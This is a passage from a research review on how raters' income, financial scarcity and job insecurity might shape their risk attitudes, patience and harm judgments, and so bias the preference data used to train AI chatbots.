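Some of these differences may come from how people answer the questions. Researchers often measure risk aversion with a list of choices between one gamble and a series of sure sums. Someone who is tired, confused or in a hurry may switch from the gamble to the sure sum at a random point. Whether that person appears cautious or bold depends on the sums listed.

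When people choose between a gamble and a list of rising sure sums, the share who look risk averse partly reflects the list's design. In a paid experiment that Dohmen and colleagues ran with 450 Germans, the gamble offered an even chance of 300 euros or nothing, with an average payoff of 150, and the sure sums ran from 0 to 190. Because most of those sums were below 150, a person who picked a switching point at random, including the option of never switching, would look risk averse about 71 percent of the time. In the experiment, 78 percent of participants did. Their choices matched their answers to the 0-to-10 risk question reasonably well, so they were not all answering at random.

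Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed this effect in a large sample of Danish adults in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. Earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse. The researchers could make that relationship either negative or positive by changing the lists so that random choices distorted the results in different ways. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to how randomly people chose, not to their attitude to risk. A link between income and risk aversion could arise in the same way if people with less money had less schooling or less time to read the questions.

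Vieider and colleagues point out that one task widely used in developing countries has no options for people who like risk, so every random choice counts as risk aversion. This casts some doubt on older reports that poor farmers are extremely risk averse. They instead used lists of guaranteed amounts, from nothing to the full prize, and estimated random error separately. Such lists are also biased, because random answers about an even-odds gamble look risk neutral. Most people are somewhat risk averse, so careless respondents appear bolder than average.

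In the French and British panel, random switching cannot explain the whole pattern. Someone who switched at random would take no gambles 12.5 percent of the time. Extra random switching among the poorest participants would therefore have lowered the share who took none, but that share rose from 17.4 to 34.7 percent on the objective measure. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle also found that participants with few resources gave contradictory answers about as often as others.

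Ticking the same column all the way down is harder to rule out because it produces no contradictions. It adds people to both extremes, and should do the same on the questions about waiting for money. But among participants with the lowest subjective resources, 15 percent were willing to wait every time, against 18 percent of the full sample. Among those with the lowest objective resources, both extremes were more common than in the full sample, so careless answers may explain part of that group's apparent caution.

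## Paydays, cash grants and scarcity experiments

Surveys that compare richer and poorer people cannot settle whether money itself changes their choices, because the two groups also differ in schooling, health and much else. Researchers get better evidence when people's finances change for reasons unrelated to their character. Such changes happen every month on payday and once or twice a year at harvest, and some researchers create them by handing out cash by lottery.

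### Before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, surveyed 3,821 Americans from two internet panels, all with household incomes of $40,000 a year or less. Nearly half had no wealth apart from any home they owned. The researchers asked participants when their money would arrive, then randomly assigned each to a survey that opened either a week before payday or a day after, so the two groups should have differed only in how much money they had at the time. In the second panel, the median bank balance and median spending over the previous week were both a third lower before payday than after.

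Participants in the first panel chose one of six coin-toss gambles, which ranged from a sure $28 to an even chance of $72 or nothing. Some participants in the second panel divided money between two assets, and a coin toss decided which one paid. The researchers paid a tenth of participants according to their choices. Neither task showed a significant difference in risk-taking. Based on the first panel's estimates, an average participant would value an even chance of $60 or $12 at about $21.90 after payday and $22.50 before it. Allowing for statistical error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about $1.15 to a rise of about $2.80.

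In that panel, about 30 percent of the people meant to answer before payday started the survey after it, which would have hidden part of any effect. In the second panel only 2 percent did, and both groups put 61 percent of their money into the cheaper asset, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on the difference. A large payday effect on small gambles therefore seems unlikely.

*Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor* (Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues, 2021) found a very different result among older Americans. It used a national survey from 1994 to 2006, when Social Security, the American state pension, arrived around the 3rd of each month. Interviewers reached people on more or less random dates. They asked each person to imagine choosing between a secure job and one with an even chance of doubling their lifetime income or cutting it by a given fraction.

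Among 527 people who depended on Social Security for more than half of their household income, risk tolerance was 0.43 standard deviations higher in the week before payday than in the week after. Someone with average risk tolerance would accept the risky job if it might cut her income by up to 35 percent, and a rise of that size would increase her limit to 47 percent.

The effect is large, but the sample was small. The researchers compared four weeks, with an average of about 130 of the 527 people in each, and effects detected in small samples tend to be overestimates. People who depended less on Social Security showed no such cycle, as one would expect if money were the cause, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

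Better support comes from Japan, where pensions arrive every second month. Akesaka and colleagues could therefore control for anything that happens in the same week of every month, such as rent payments. Among 2,728 older Japanese people, risk tolerance was 0.29 standard deviations higher in the week before the pension arrived than in the week after.

The two sets of results may not conflict, because Akesaka and colleagues asked people who were 69 on average about imaginary gambles with a lifetime's income, while Carvalho and colleagues offered small amounts of real money to people who were mostly younger. The estimate from the first panel also pointed towards more risk-taking before payday, though it was too small to distinguish from chance. But participants in the French and British panel described earlier tended to take less risk when their objective resources fell.

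### When a cash shortage looks like impatience

Payday had a clearer effect on choices about time. Carvalho and colleagues asked 1,060 participants to divide $500 between an earlier cheque and a later one that usually earned interest. The earlier cheque would go out either that day or in four weeks. Making it immediate led people surveyed before payday to move $10.60 more into it than people surveyed after payday did. The difference was statistically clear but only about 2 percent of the money.

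Choosing a smaller payment now over a larger one later may have little to do with impatience. Suppose a tenant is 100 euros short of her rent, which is due tomorrow, and her landlord charges a late fee of 30 euros. She can have 100 euros today or 120 in a month. If she waits, the fee leaves her with 90, so she takes the 100 even if she doesn't mind waiting. If her rent were already paid, she would choose the 120. An economist who saw only her first choice would mistake her shortage of cash for impatience.

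To tell the two apart, Carvalho and colleagues offered work instead of money. Participants chose between a shorter survey due soon and a 30-minute survey due a month later. Being short of cash is no reason to finish a survey early, and the two groups chose alike. The effect on money choices also appeared mainly among people without a credit card. Among cardholders it was half as large and not statistically significant, although the difference between people with and without cards could be chance. These results suggest that cash flow explains most of the effect.

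Other experiments suggest that feelings about waiting can change as well. Bartoš and colleagues (2018) asked Ugandan farmers to think about either a severe or a minor money problem, then let them decide when to enjoy some entertainment and when to do some work. Farmers who had thought about the severe problem wanted the entertainment sooner and the work later. A cash shortage can't easily explain the difference, because having entertainment sooner doesn't bring in money. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* points out that cash shortages make studies of drought hard to interpret, since a family may simply need food today. It uses a laboratory experiment to avoid this problem and still concludes that a loss of income increases time discounting.

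People may be more willing to commit to a patient choice when they are short of money. In an experiment reported in *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) offered 1,229 people a way to make that commitment in advance. Those who decided eight days before payday were 34 percent more likely to accept than those who decided one day after it. Perhaps people running out of money see more clearly why they would want to save, even if they would struggle to do it unaided.

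The cause of a rater's impatience matters more than its size. A rater who compares two answers about a stranger's start-up earns the same whichever she picks, so having her own rent due tomorrow gives her no practical reason to prefer that the stranger take a salary now over shares later. Impatience caused by a shortage of cash should therefore mostly stay out of the ratings, and only a change in how she feels about waiting could affect them.

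### Cash grants and debt relief

Paydays are predictable and change people's finances for only a few days. The difference between a badly paid rater and a well-paid one lasts for months or years, so long-running cash grants would be a better comparison, but few of them have produced results on risk attitudes.

The most promising study is an American trial run by the non-profit OpenResearch, which gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Miller, Bartik and colleagues, lists planned tests of risk preferences, loss aversion, time preferences and attention. OpenResearch's *Study outcomes* confirms that the researchers measured risk and time preferences throughout the trial. If everyone answered, a trial of this size could reliably detect a change as small as about 0.11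 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect in the American pension study. But the researchers do not appear to have published their results for risk and time preferences.

The trial's other results are only suggestive. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that the money brought large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security. If the payments change people's choices by reducing stress, three years of payments might change those choices for only part of that time. OpenResearch reports that recipients also expressed interest in starting businesses. That could reflect a greater taste for risk, or just that someone guaranteed $1,000 a month can better afford a failed business.

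A trial in Compton, California, paid some households twice a month and others once a quarter, which is a good design for testing whether the timing of pay affects risk-taking. The Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* lists outcomes including debt, work, well-being and food security, but not risk or time preferences.

Research on cash grants in poorer countries has focused mainly on children and on whether recipients work less. Miller, Bartik and colleagues cite a review of eight programmes that found no systematic effect on work. Cassidy (2018) studied windfalls and found that people with less money were more impatient, but, like Carvalho and colleagues, attributed this to cash flow.

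Debt relief is the closest available substitute for a long-running grant. Ong and colleagues (2019) followed low-income people in Singapore before and after a programme paid off debts worth about three months of their income. Afterwards they were less impatient, less risk averse and better at a test of attention. The study had no control group, so practice could explain the better test scores, and other changes in people's lives could explain the rest. Still, the result for risk is the opposite of that in the pension studies, where pensioners in the United States and Japan were less risk averse just before their money came.

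### Does scarcity use up attention?

Scarcity theory, which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out in *Scarcity* (2013), may explain why lack of money might change decisions in general. Someone who has to work out which bill can wait keeps returning to the problem, which leaves her less attention and working memory for other things. She therefore relies on quick judgments, which according to the theory tend to be more impatient and more risk averse. A rater worried about rent would then lean towards the safe answer even when the question had nothing to do with her own money.

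The best-known evidence comes from Indian sugarcane farmers. Mani and colleagues (2013) tested the same farmers before the harvest, when money was short, and after it. The farmers scored the equivalent of 9 or 10 IQ points lower on a reasoning test before the harvest. But they all took the pre-harvest test first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Preparing for a harvest is also hard work, and tired people do worse on tests.

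Carvalho and colleagues gave their second panel one of the tests the Indian farmers had taken, which measures how well people ignore a distracting number. Average response times before and after payday differed by 0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.05. They calculated that the gap among the farmers was 1.12 standard deviations.

Mani and colleagues replied in 2020 that a payday is too small a change to test the theory, partly because many participants received several payments a month. Spending figures count against this reply. People in the second panel spent 48 percent less on average before payday than after it, while in a pilot study of 188 Indian farmers, total spending was only 10 percent lower before the harvest. Mani and colleagues also reported that attention declined as payday approached. This result is harder to dismiss, although participants had some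 choice about when to answer, and those who delayed may have differed from the others.

The predictability of income may matter more than the amount. Lichand and Mani (2020) found that Brazilian farmers did worse on attention tests when rain was scarce and their income uncertain, while payday made no difference except in the poorest regions. Platform workers whose earnings vary from month to month are more like these farmers than like pensioners paid on a fixed date. If it is mainly uncertainty that occupies people's minds, payday studies could miss much of the effect of precarity.

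#### Two meta-analyses

Two attempts to combine the research on money and mental performance reached quite different estimates. De Almeida and colleagues (2024) combined 256 effects from 29 datasets and concluded that scarcity is associated with scores 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations lower. At the middle of that range, a randomly chosen person with enough money would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 62 percent of the time.

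Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.18), which lowers the 62 percent to 52. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit the assumption that an effect exists with how well they fit the assumption that it doesn't. Theirs was 1.35, so the 26 effects from 14 studies with 30,341 participants hardly favoured either assumption.

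The main reason for the gap is that the two teams combined different kinds of study. De Almeida and colleagues included many that compared people with more and less money. Szecsi and colleagues accepted only experiments and natural experiments in which real money had changed before the test, and left out loans and imaginary sums. In the larger collection, education accounted for about 60 percent of the effect. Removing that share from the middle estimate leaves about 0.17, which is just inside the range that Szecsi and colleagues found. Poverty can itself cut schooling short, so the larger figure may still reflect a real effect of growing up poor, but it is much weaker evidence of how late pay would affect a rater's concentration.

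Cash grant studies gave moderate support for an effect, with a Bayes factor of about 8, while payday studies gave moderate support for no effect, but these subgroup results changed with the method of analysis. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) randomly gave one-time grants of up to $2,000 in a study of 5,243 Americans in poverty. Szecsi and colleagues list this study with trials in Liberia and Canada that did not consistently reproduce the effect on mental performance.

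#### From worry to risk

Some laboratory evidence supports the last step of the theory. Deck and Jahedi (2015) found that people given a second mental task became more risk averse and more impatient about money. But money worries don't seem to have the same effect. Dalton and colleagues (2020) asked owners of small shops in Vietnam to think about either a large or a small financial setback. Those who thought about the large one reported more stress, did no worse on a reasoning test and became less risk averse, which is the reverse of what scarcity theory predicts.

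Money could also affect risk attitudes through stress. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) argued that poverty causes stress and low mood, which may then make people short-sighted and risk averse. The pension studies support the first claim but not the second. Akesaka and colleagues found no change in mental performance around payday, but people who relied on Social Security were about 8 percentage points more likely to report feeling depressed before payday than after, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a separate Japanese survey, pensioners felt more anxious about money before payday and placed themselves lower in society. Akesaka and colleagues suggest that feeling poorer than others may tempt people to gamble to catch up. They also list laboratory experiments in which stress made people more cautious, less cautious or neither, so a developer who knew that a rater was stressed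 could not predict how it would affect her choices.

O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated a set of scarcity experiments, and most of the replications did not reach statistical significance. In three of the four that did, participants thought about a financial constraint and then made a financial or consumer decision. FORRT's *Stuck in Time*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one experiment on lost income and time discounting among the successes. These results support effects on people's own spending more than effects on unrelated tasks, and rating a chatbot's answers is closer to an unrelated task.

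### Childhood poverty and threat

Some psychologists think money shapes risk-taking much earlier in life. According to life history theory, a child who grows up with little learns to take what she can while it is there, and returns to this habit when the world seems dangerous. Griskevicius and colleagues (2011) found support for this idea in an experiment with 71 students. After reminders of death, those from poorer homes took more financial risks and were less willing to wait for money.

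In *Childhood Poverty and Its Impact on Financial Decision Making Under Threat* (2025), Gladstone, Lehman and Decker repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 American adults, whose average age was about 40. A randomly chosen half read an article about rising violence and death, and the others read about someone who had lost his keys. All participants then chose between sure sums and gambles, and between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

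The effect on risk was still present, but barely. After reading the violent article, people from poorer homes made less than one more risky choice out of seven than people from richer homes, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*. Childhood poverty explained under 1 percent of the differences in risk-taking, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *How does growing up poor influence financial decision-making?* (2025). In the German survey described earlier, household income accounted for about 4 percent. The effect on impatience disappeared in the full sample, although younger participants showed a slight tendency toward it.

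Raters who label violent material read text similar to that article throughout their working day, so the effect could in principle reach their judgments. But the effect is so small that even a developer who knew everything about raters' childhoods could predict almost nothing about their appetite for risk.

### Which effects are best supported

The evidence is strongest for time discounting. People short of money chose earlier rewards in the payday experiment, in the study of windfalls and before debt relief, and the result from Uganda suggests that cash flow does not fully explain this. However, nothing changed in the effort task around payday, people in Dykstra's experiment were more willing to commit to patience before payday than after it, and the childhood study, which concerns circumstances long past, found no effect in its full sample. The part of the effect that could influence how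 a rater judges someone else's choices is probably smaller than the part that concerns her own bills.

Pension results from two countries are evidence that money sometimes affects risk-taking, but the direction varies between studies. Being short of money was associated with more risk-taking among pensioners and Vietnamese shopkeepers, less among indebted Singaporeans, and about the same amount in the only large payday experiment with real money. A developer could not use these studies to predict whether paying raters more would make their judgments bolder or more cautious.

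Mental performance ranks last, even though researchers have tested it on far more people. If a shortage of money does reduce concentration, the effect is probably small and would most likely make ratings more careless. Careless ratings add noise to preference data, but they would make a model more cautious only if careless raters chose the cautious answer more often, for instance because it was longer or came first.

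## Income and judgments of harm

The studies of paydays and cash grants examined choices about people's own money and time. Raters also judge how harmful a request or an answer is, and developers use these harm judgments to teach a model when to refuse. Someone who gambles with her own savings may still be strict about what a chatbot should tell a stranger, so the effect of income on harm judgments needs to be studied separately. If poorer raters see more harm in the same answers, a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse more often.

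### Social class and moral judgment

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about acts that offend people but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, saw them as moral violations. Haidt writes on his homepage that judgments varied much more by social class than by country.

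Among the participants who condemned the acts, emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than beliefs about harm did. A rater might similarly mark a disgusting joke as harmful without being able to name a victim. But elite students differ from other people in schooling and prospects as well as family money, and many have little income of their own. The result may reflect education more than income.

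PsyPost's *Study finds the less well-off are more opposed to harmful anti-social behaviors* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Pitesa and Thau prompted some participants to feel less wealthy. These participants were more likely than others to judge harmful acts as wrong, but judged harmless acts about the same. However, feeling poorer for a few minutes is not the same as being poor, and O'Donnell and colleagues could not replicate most of the scarcity experiments they repeated.

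Côté, Piff and Willer (2013), in *For Whom Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, tested whether richer people are more willing to harm one person to help several. They recruited 277 Americans on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Anthropic found some of its early raters. When asked whether it was appropriate to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers, 32 percent said yes.

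Each point on a seven-point scale of financial comfort raised the odds of approval by about half. At that rate, roughly 43 percent of people one standard deviation above the average would approve, compared with 22 percent of those one standard deviation below it. The scale covered both current worries, such as paying bills, and childhood wealth.

In another version, the participant is driving the trolley and can hit a switch that diverts it towards one worker instead of five. 69 percent approved of hitting the switch, and the link with financial comfort was weaker and not statistically significant. Côté and colleagues expected a weaker link because the harm is less direct and provokes a weaker emotional reaction. When a chatbot's answer harms someone, it usually does so indirectly too, through what the user does with it. Ratings of chatbot answers may therefore depend less on class than judgments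 about the footbridge do.

Côté and colleagues then gave 229 people a decision that seemed to affect real payments. Participants could take up to five raffle entries from one person, and each entry they took gave three other people two entries each. Participants took 1.4 entries on average. People with higher household incomes took more, but the correlation was only 0.16, so income accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation. The predicted difference between the lowest income bracket (under $15,000) and the highest (over $150,000) was about 0.9 entries.

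Richer participants also reported less empathy for the person who lost entries, which explained part of the difference. In a third experiment, with 91 people, the link between income and taking entries shrank when participants had first imagined how the loser would feel. In *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*, Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017) repeated this experiment with 226 and then 295 people. Only the second attempt reproduced the original result. When they combined all three samples, the plausible range for the effect ran from the original size to almost nothing. These replications tested the role of empathy, not the footbridge result.

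All three lines of research suggest that poorer raters would be somewhat stricter, because they either condemn more acts or give more weight to the person harmed. None of this research involved rating AI, though, and raters usually have written instructions.

### Two rating studies that recorded income

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the more informative of two studies that recorded raters' incomes. The researchers paid 100 Americans $15 an hour to score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Participants had to imagine that the chatbot would answer helpfully and accurately. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

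Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27 percent of the variation in harm scores. The raters' traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower harm scores, while those who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ones. The researchers' statistical procedure, which drops predictors that add too little, dropped income.

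Li and colleagues found one small effect involving income. Richer raters gave lower scores to requests related to self-harm, with a coefficient of −0.017. When a request was one standard deviation more strongly about self-harm, a rater whose income was one standard deviation higher scored it 0.017 standard deviations lower than the other effects would predict. If scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be about half a point out of 100.

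Even this effect may be a coincidence. The researchers had 13 rater traits and more than 60 request features, giving over 800 possible combinations. If none had a real effect, about 15 would still look at least this strong by chance. The selection procedure narrowed the list before the final test but used the same data, so it doesn't rule out coincidence.

#### What 100 raters can detect

The study contains 15,000 scores but only 100 incomes. To test whether richer raters are slightly more lenient on everything, a researcher compares each rater's average score with that rater's income. Having each person score more requests makes the averages more precise but doesn't increase the number of people. With 100 people, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. If the true correlation were 0.16, as in the raffle experiment, a study of this size would miss it about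 two times in three. Testing for an effect that small reliably takes about 300 raters.

Li and colleagues' analysis of traits accounted for some requests getting higher scores than others, but does not appear to have accounted for some raters being stricter than others. It therefore treated one person's 150 scores almost as if they came from 150 people. If differences in strictness caused a tenth of the variation in scores, the 15,000 scores would contain only as much information about a trait like income as about 940 independent scores. The reported effects of education and politics are thus less certain than they look. The same omission makes the result for income a little more convincing, because the procedure dropped income even though the analysis made effects of traits easier to find.

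The raters differed from one another in consistent ways, but income, age and politics capture little of these differences. When the researchers showed the language model GPT-4.1 a hundred of one rater's scores, it predicted that rater's other scores with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. With the group's average scores instead, the error was about 25.

#### Four people and a thousand dilemmas

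The other study, *Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024), deliberately recruited annotators from opposite ends of the income scale. Two people with incomes above $200,000 and two with incomes below $40,000 judged 1,000 invented dilemmas. In a typical one, a pharmacist catches a mother who is short of money stealing nutritional supplements for her malnourished child, and the annotators had to choose whether the mother or the pharmacist was in the wrong.

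Singh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when there are only two possible answers, because annotators will often agree by accident. The richer pair blamed the poor person's opponent in about 47 percent of cases, and the poorer pair did so in about 36 percent. One annotator from each pair, answering at random at those rates, would agree 51 percent of the time. The kappa between the rich and poor annotators was 0.14, meaning they agreed on about 58 percent of the dilemmas. Within the pairs it was 0.78 and 0.79, or agreement on about 90 percent.

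These numbers are weaker evidence that income divides people than they appear, because each income group had only two people. Suppose the four annotators formed two like-minded pairs for reasons unrelated to money, such as religion or where they grew up. Four people can form two pairs in only three ways, so those pairs would match the income groups by chance one time in three. Using a thousand dilemmas does not help, because it only measures the same four people's opinions more precisely.

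The richer pair more often blamed the other side rather than the poor person, which is also puzzling because one might expect poorer annotators to be more sympathetic. Yet in the 13 examples that Singh and colleagues use to introduce the dataset, the poorer pair took the poor person's side six times and the richer pair three times. The examples may be unrepresentative, but a mix-up of the labels would produce the same discrepancy.

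If the percentages are correct, the poorer pair was stricter about breaking rules, as in the experiment by Pitesa and Thau. If the labels are swapped, the poorer pair was more lenient towards people who steal or cheat out of need, and a model trained on its judgments might be more willing to help a user who can't afford medicine get around the rules. The study is too small to show which is true.

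### Education, ethnicity and other characteristics

Larger rating studies usually leave out income but include characteristics related to it. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) includes ratings collected from 1,484 Americans. Of these, 262 rated how offensive online comments were and 506 rated how polite emails were, both on five-point scales. The table compares different groups' ratings of the same texts, after allowing for the other characteristics in the study.

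| Comparison | Difference in offensiveness | Difference in politeness |
|---|---|---|
| College degree versus high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree versus high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Aged 60–64 versus 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Black versus White | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Women versus men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |

Pei and Jurgens found that education made almost no difference to how offensive people found a comment, although more educated people found the same emails less polite. Li and colleagues found that more educated raters saw less harm. Both results may be right, since the studies asked about different things, but an effect that appears for harm and not for offensiveness is hard to generalize. Pei and Jurgens also treated ratings by the same person as independent, so their results are less precise than their published margins of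 error suggest.

Even a clear effect of education would be weak evidence for an effect of income. In Li and colleagues' sample, the correlation between the two was 0.24, so education accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in income. A sample of raters could include well-paid electricians without degrees and graduates who can't find steady work, and ranking them by education would put the lower earners first.

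#### How a different pool changes a verdict

Small average differences can still change the outcome for borderline material. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The researchers recruited similar numbers of raters from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, but did not group them by income.

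They then simulated a developer hiring only one kind of rater. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and checked whether the averages fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images for which the two classifications differed in the same direction at least half the time.

South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, as groups, each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the rest of the pool would have passed, or about 5 or 6 percent of the 450 images in this category. White raters showed a weaker opposite pattern, missing 17 cases of bias that other raters flagged. The researchers had selected images on which earlier raters disagreed, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary material. Nobody appears to have run the same simulation with rich and poor raters.

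The wording of the question also affected the size of the differences. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful raters themselves found an image, a randomly chosen Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50 percent would mean no difference. When they asked how harmful other people would find it, the figure fell to 53 percent. For women compared with men, it fell from 55 to 52 percent.

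*Just a strange pic* (2025), which also studied image ratings, found that the difference between these two kinds of score was about a third as large among Black raters as among White raters. The paper notes that safety tasks usually don't separate the two questions, so raters have to guess whose safety they are judging. If money worries make some material more upsetting, they might affect ratings less when a developer asks explicitly about harm to others.

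A rater's connection to the subject may affect her judgments of harm more than a general tendency to be strict. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content aimed at Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content aimed at Asians as less toxic. Income could have a similar effect. A rater in debt might see more harm than others do in an answer that recommends a payday loan, but not in one about fireworks. A study that averaged her ratings over all subjects could miss this difference.

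#### Stable choices about advice

The evidence on advice comes from a Google study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). For each of more than 2,000 short requests for advice, ten of the study's 550 raters chose the better of two courses of action. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked her savings or work schedule. All the raters who judged this request advised her to wait, while the chatbot Grok 4 told her to book.

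In the scenarios about impulsiveness, English raters chose the impulsive action 43 percent of the time and American raters 41 percent. The youngest age group chose it 43 percent of the time and the oldest 41 percent, while men and women both chose it 42 percent of the time. These results are the most relevant to the start-up example because many of the scenarios also involve a choice between acting now and being careful.

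Taubenfeld and colleagues do not report income or education, so the stability they found across age and gender is only indirect evidence about the effect of income. Equal averages can also hide disagreements over particular cases, as they did among the insecure participants in the French and British panel.

### Does income matter once other differences are taken into account?

Only Li and colleagues considered income together with education, age and politics in ratings of AI requests, and they found no general effect. A large effect on overall strictness is therefore unlikely. But with 100 raters, even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction. That range includes the raffle result, which held after Côté and colleagues controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, religiosity and politics. They did not control for education,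 which could explain part of the apparent effect of income.

Country is harder to separate from income because the relevant studies mostly recruited Americans, or Americans and Britons. A developer who moves harm rating from Ohio to Kenya gets raters with different incomes, but also different laws, religions and ideas about what is offensive. Haidt's comparison of Brazil and the United States suggests that class can matter more than country, but it covered only two countries and only acts that hurt nobody. None of these studies compared harm ratings by rich and poor raters in several countries.

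Other economic circumstances might also matter, but none of the AI rating studies reports savings, debt or job security, so they cannot show whether financial scarcity or precarity affects harm judgments. The closest evidence is the footbridge experiment, but its scale combined worry about bills with childhood wealth. Two widely used public datasets do not seem to fill this gap, and neither appears to include income. DICES, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, includes raters' education, and PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, includes education and employment status.

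Even if a larger study found that poorer raters flagged more answers, the reason would still need explaining. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish raters who misunderstand a task or carry it out wrongly from those who interpret a vague rule differently and those who hold different values. Their method learns a simple set of rules from each person's labels. Applying it to DICES, they found that demographic groups prioritized different safety concerns.

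How a developer should respond to differences in harm ratings depends on their cause. Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon and the chatbot refuses. A rater who is hurrying because she is paid by the task may mark the exchange as harmful because of the question, although the instructions ask only about the answer. Her ratings would make her look more cautious than other raters, but clearer instructions or hourly pay might remove the difference without any change in her values or savings.

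## Judging risk for someone else under insecure work

Money trouble could change the risks raters take with their own savings without changing the advice they prefer for a stranger. Whether it affects both probably depends on why a rater is cautious. A rater who owes rent and has no savings would stay in a steady job herself, but the user in the start-up example has 6,000 euros saved, so that reason doesn't apply to the user. A rater who dislikes uncertainty may feel uneasy on the user's behalf too. A rater who has watched relatives spend a year looking for work may believe that a steady job is hard to replace, and because that belief is about the job market, it matters as much for the user's decision as for the rater's own.

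If poverty affects choices only through present need, as in the desperation threshold model, a rater's shortage of money should have little effect on her ratings. Years of insecure work could still shape her tastes and beliefs, which could in turn affect her ratings.

### Choices made for other people

*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies comparing the risks people take for themselves with those they take for somebody else. There was no overall difference across the 7,576 participants. People took more risk for others in social matters, such as asking someone out, and less in medical ones. With money, they took more risk for others when the choice involved possible gains and less when it involved possible losses.

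The average difference between people's choices for themselves and for strangers can be zero whether or not their personal risk attitudes carry over. Suppose two people have certainty equivalents of 300 and 380 euros for the same gamble. If they choose for strangers exactly as they do for themselves, the average stays at 340 euros. It also stays at 340 if both treat the gamble as worth 340 to a stranger, but then their choices no longer reflect their personal attitudes.

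*Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports that risk-averse participants took more risk for others than for themselves, while risk-seeking participants took less. The difference appeared when they chose for a stranger, as a rater does, but not when they chose for a friend. Some of it could be regression to the mean, since people who look unusually cautious partly by chance will look less cautious when measured again.

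Raters' incomes would be only weakly related to their risk judgments for strangers, even if their own risk attitudes influenced those judgments fairly strongly. In the German survey described earlier, income and risk attitude had a correlation of 0.20. If raters' own attitudes had a correlation of 0.5 with their judgments for strangers, which is only a guess, and income affected those judgments only through raters' attitudes, the correlation between income and the judgments would be 0.10, and income would account for about 1 percent of the variation in them.

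Experiments disagree about whether people are more careful with a stranger's gains than with their own. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that people were less careful, while *Self-Other Differences in Decision Making Under Risk* (2018) reports that they were more careful. The extra caution in the 2018 study disappeared when neither option was safe, and the paper suggests that people felt responsible for the outcome. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports extra caution for others when participants learned the odds from experience, but not when they read a description of them. The start-up question states no odds, so raters have to rely on what they have seen or heard.

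Accountability can also matter. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves. The difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable. Raters whose clients check their work are accountable in a similar way. But the meta-analysis left out studies of ratings and advice, so it covers only people who made the decision themselves.

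### Advisers who invest as they advise

Financial advisers are closer to raters in one respect, because their job is to recommend risks to other people. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) analysed records on more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. Clients' recorded characteristics, including age, income and stated risk tolerance, explained only 13 percent of the variation in how much of their portfolio was in shares. Adding the identity of each client's adviser raised the figure to 32 percent. The difference between advisers at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 20 percentage points in the proportion of a client's portfolio held in shares.

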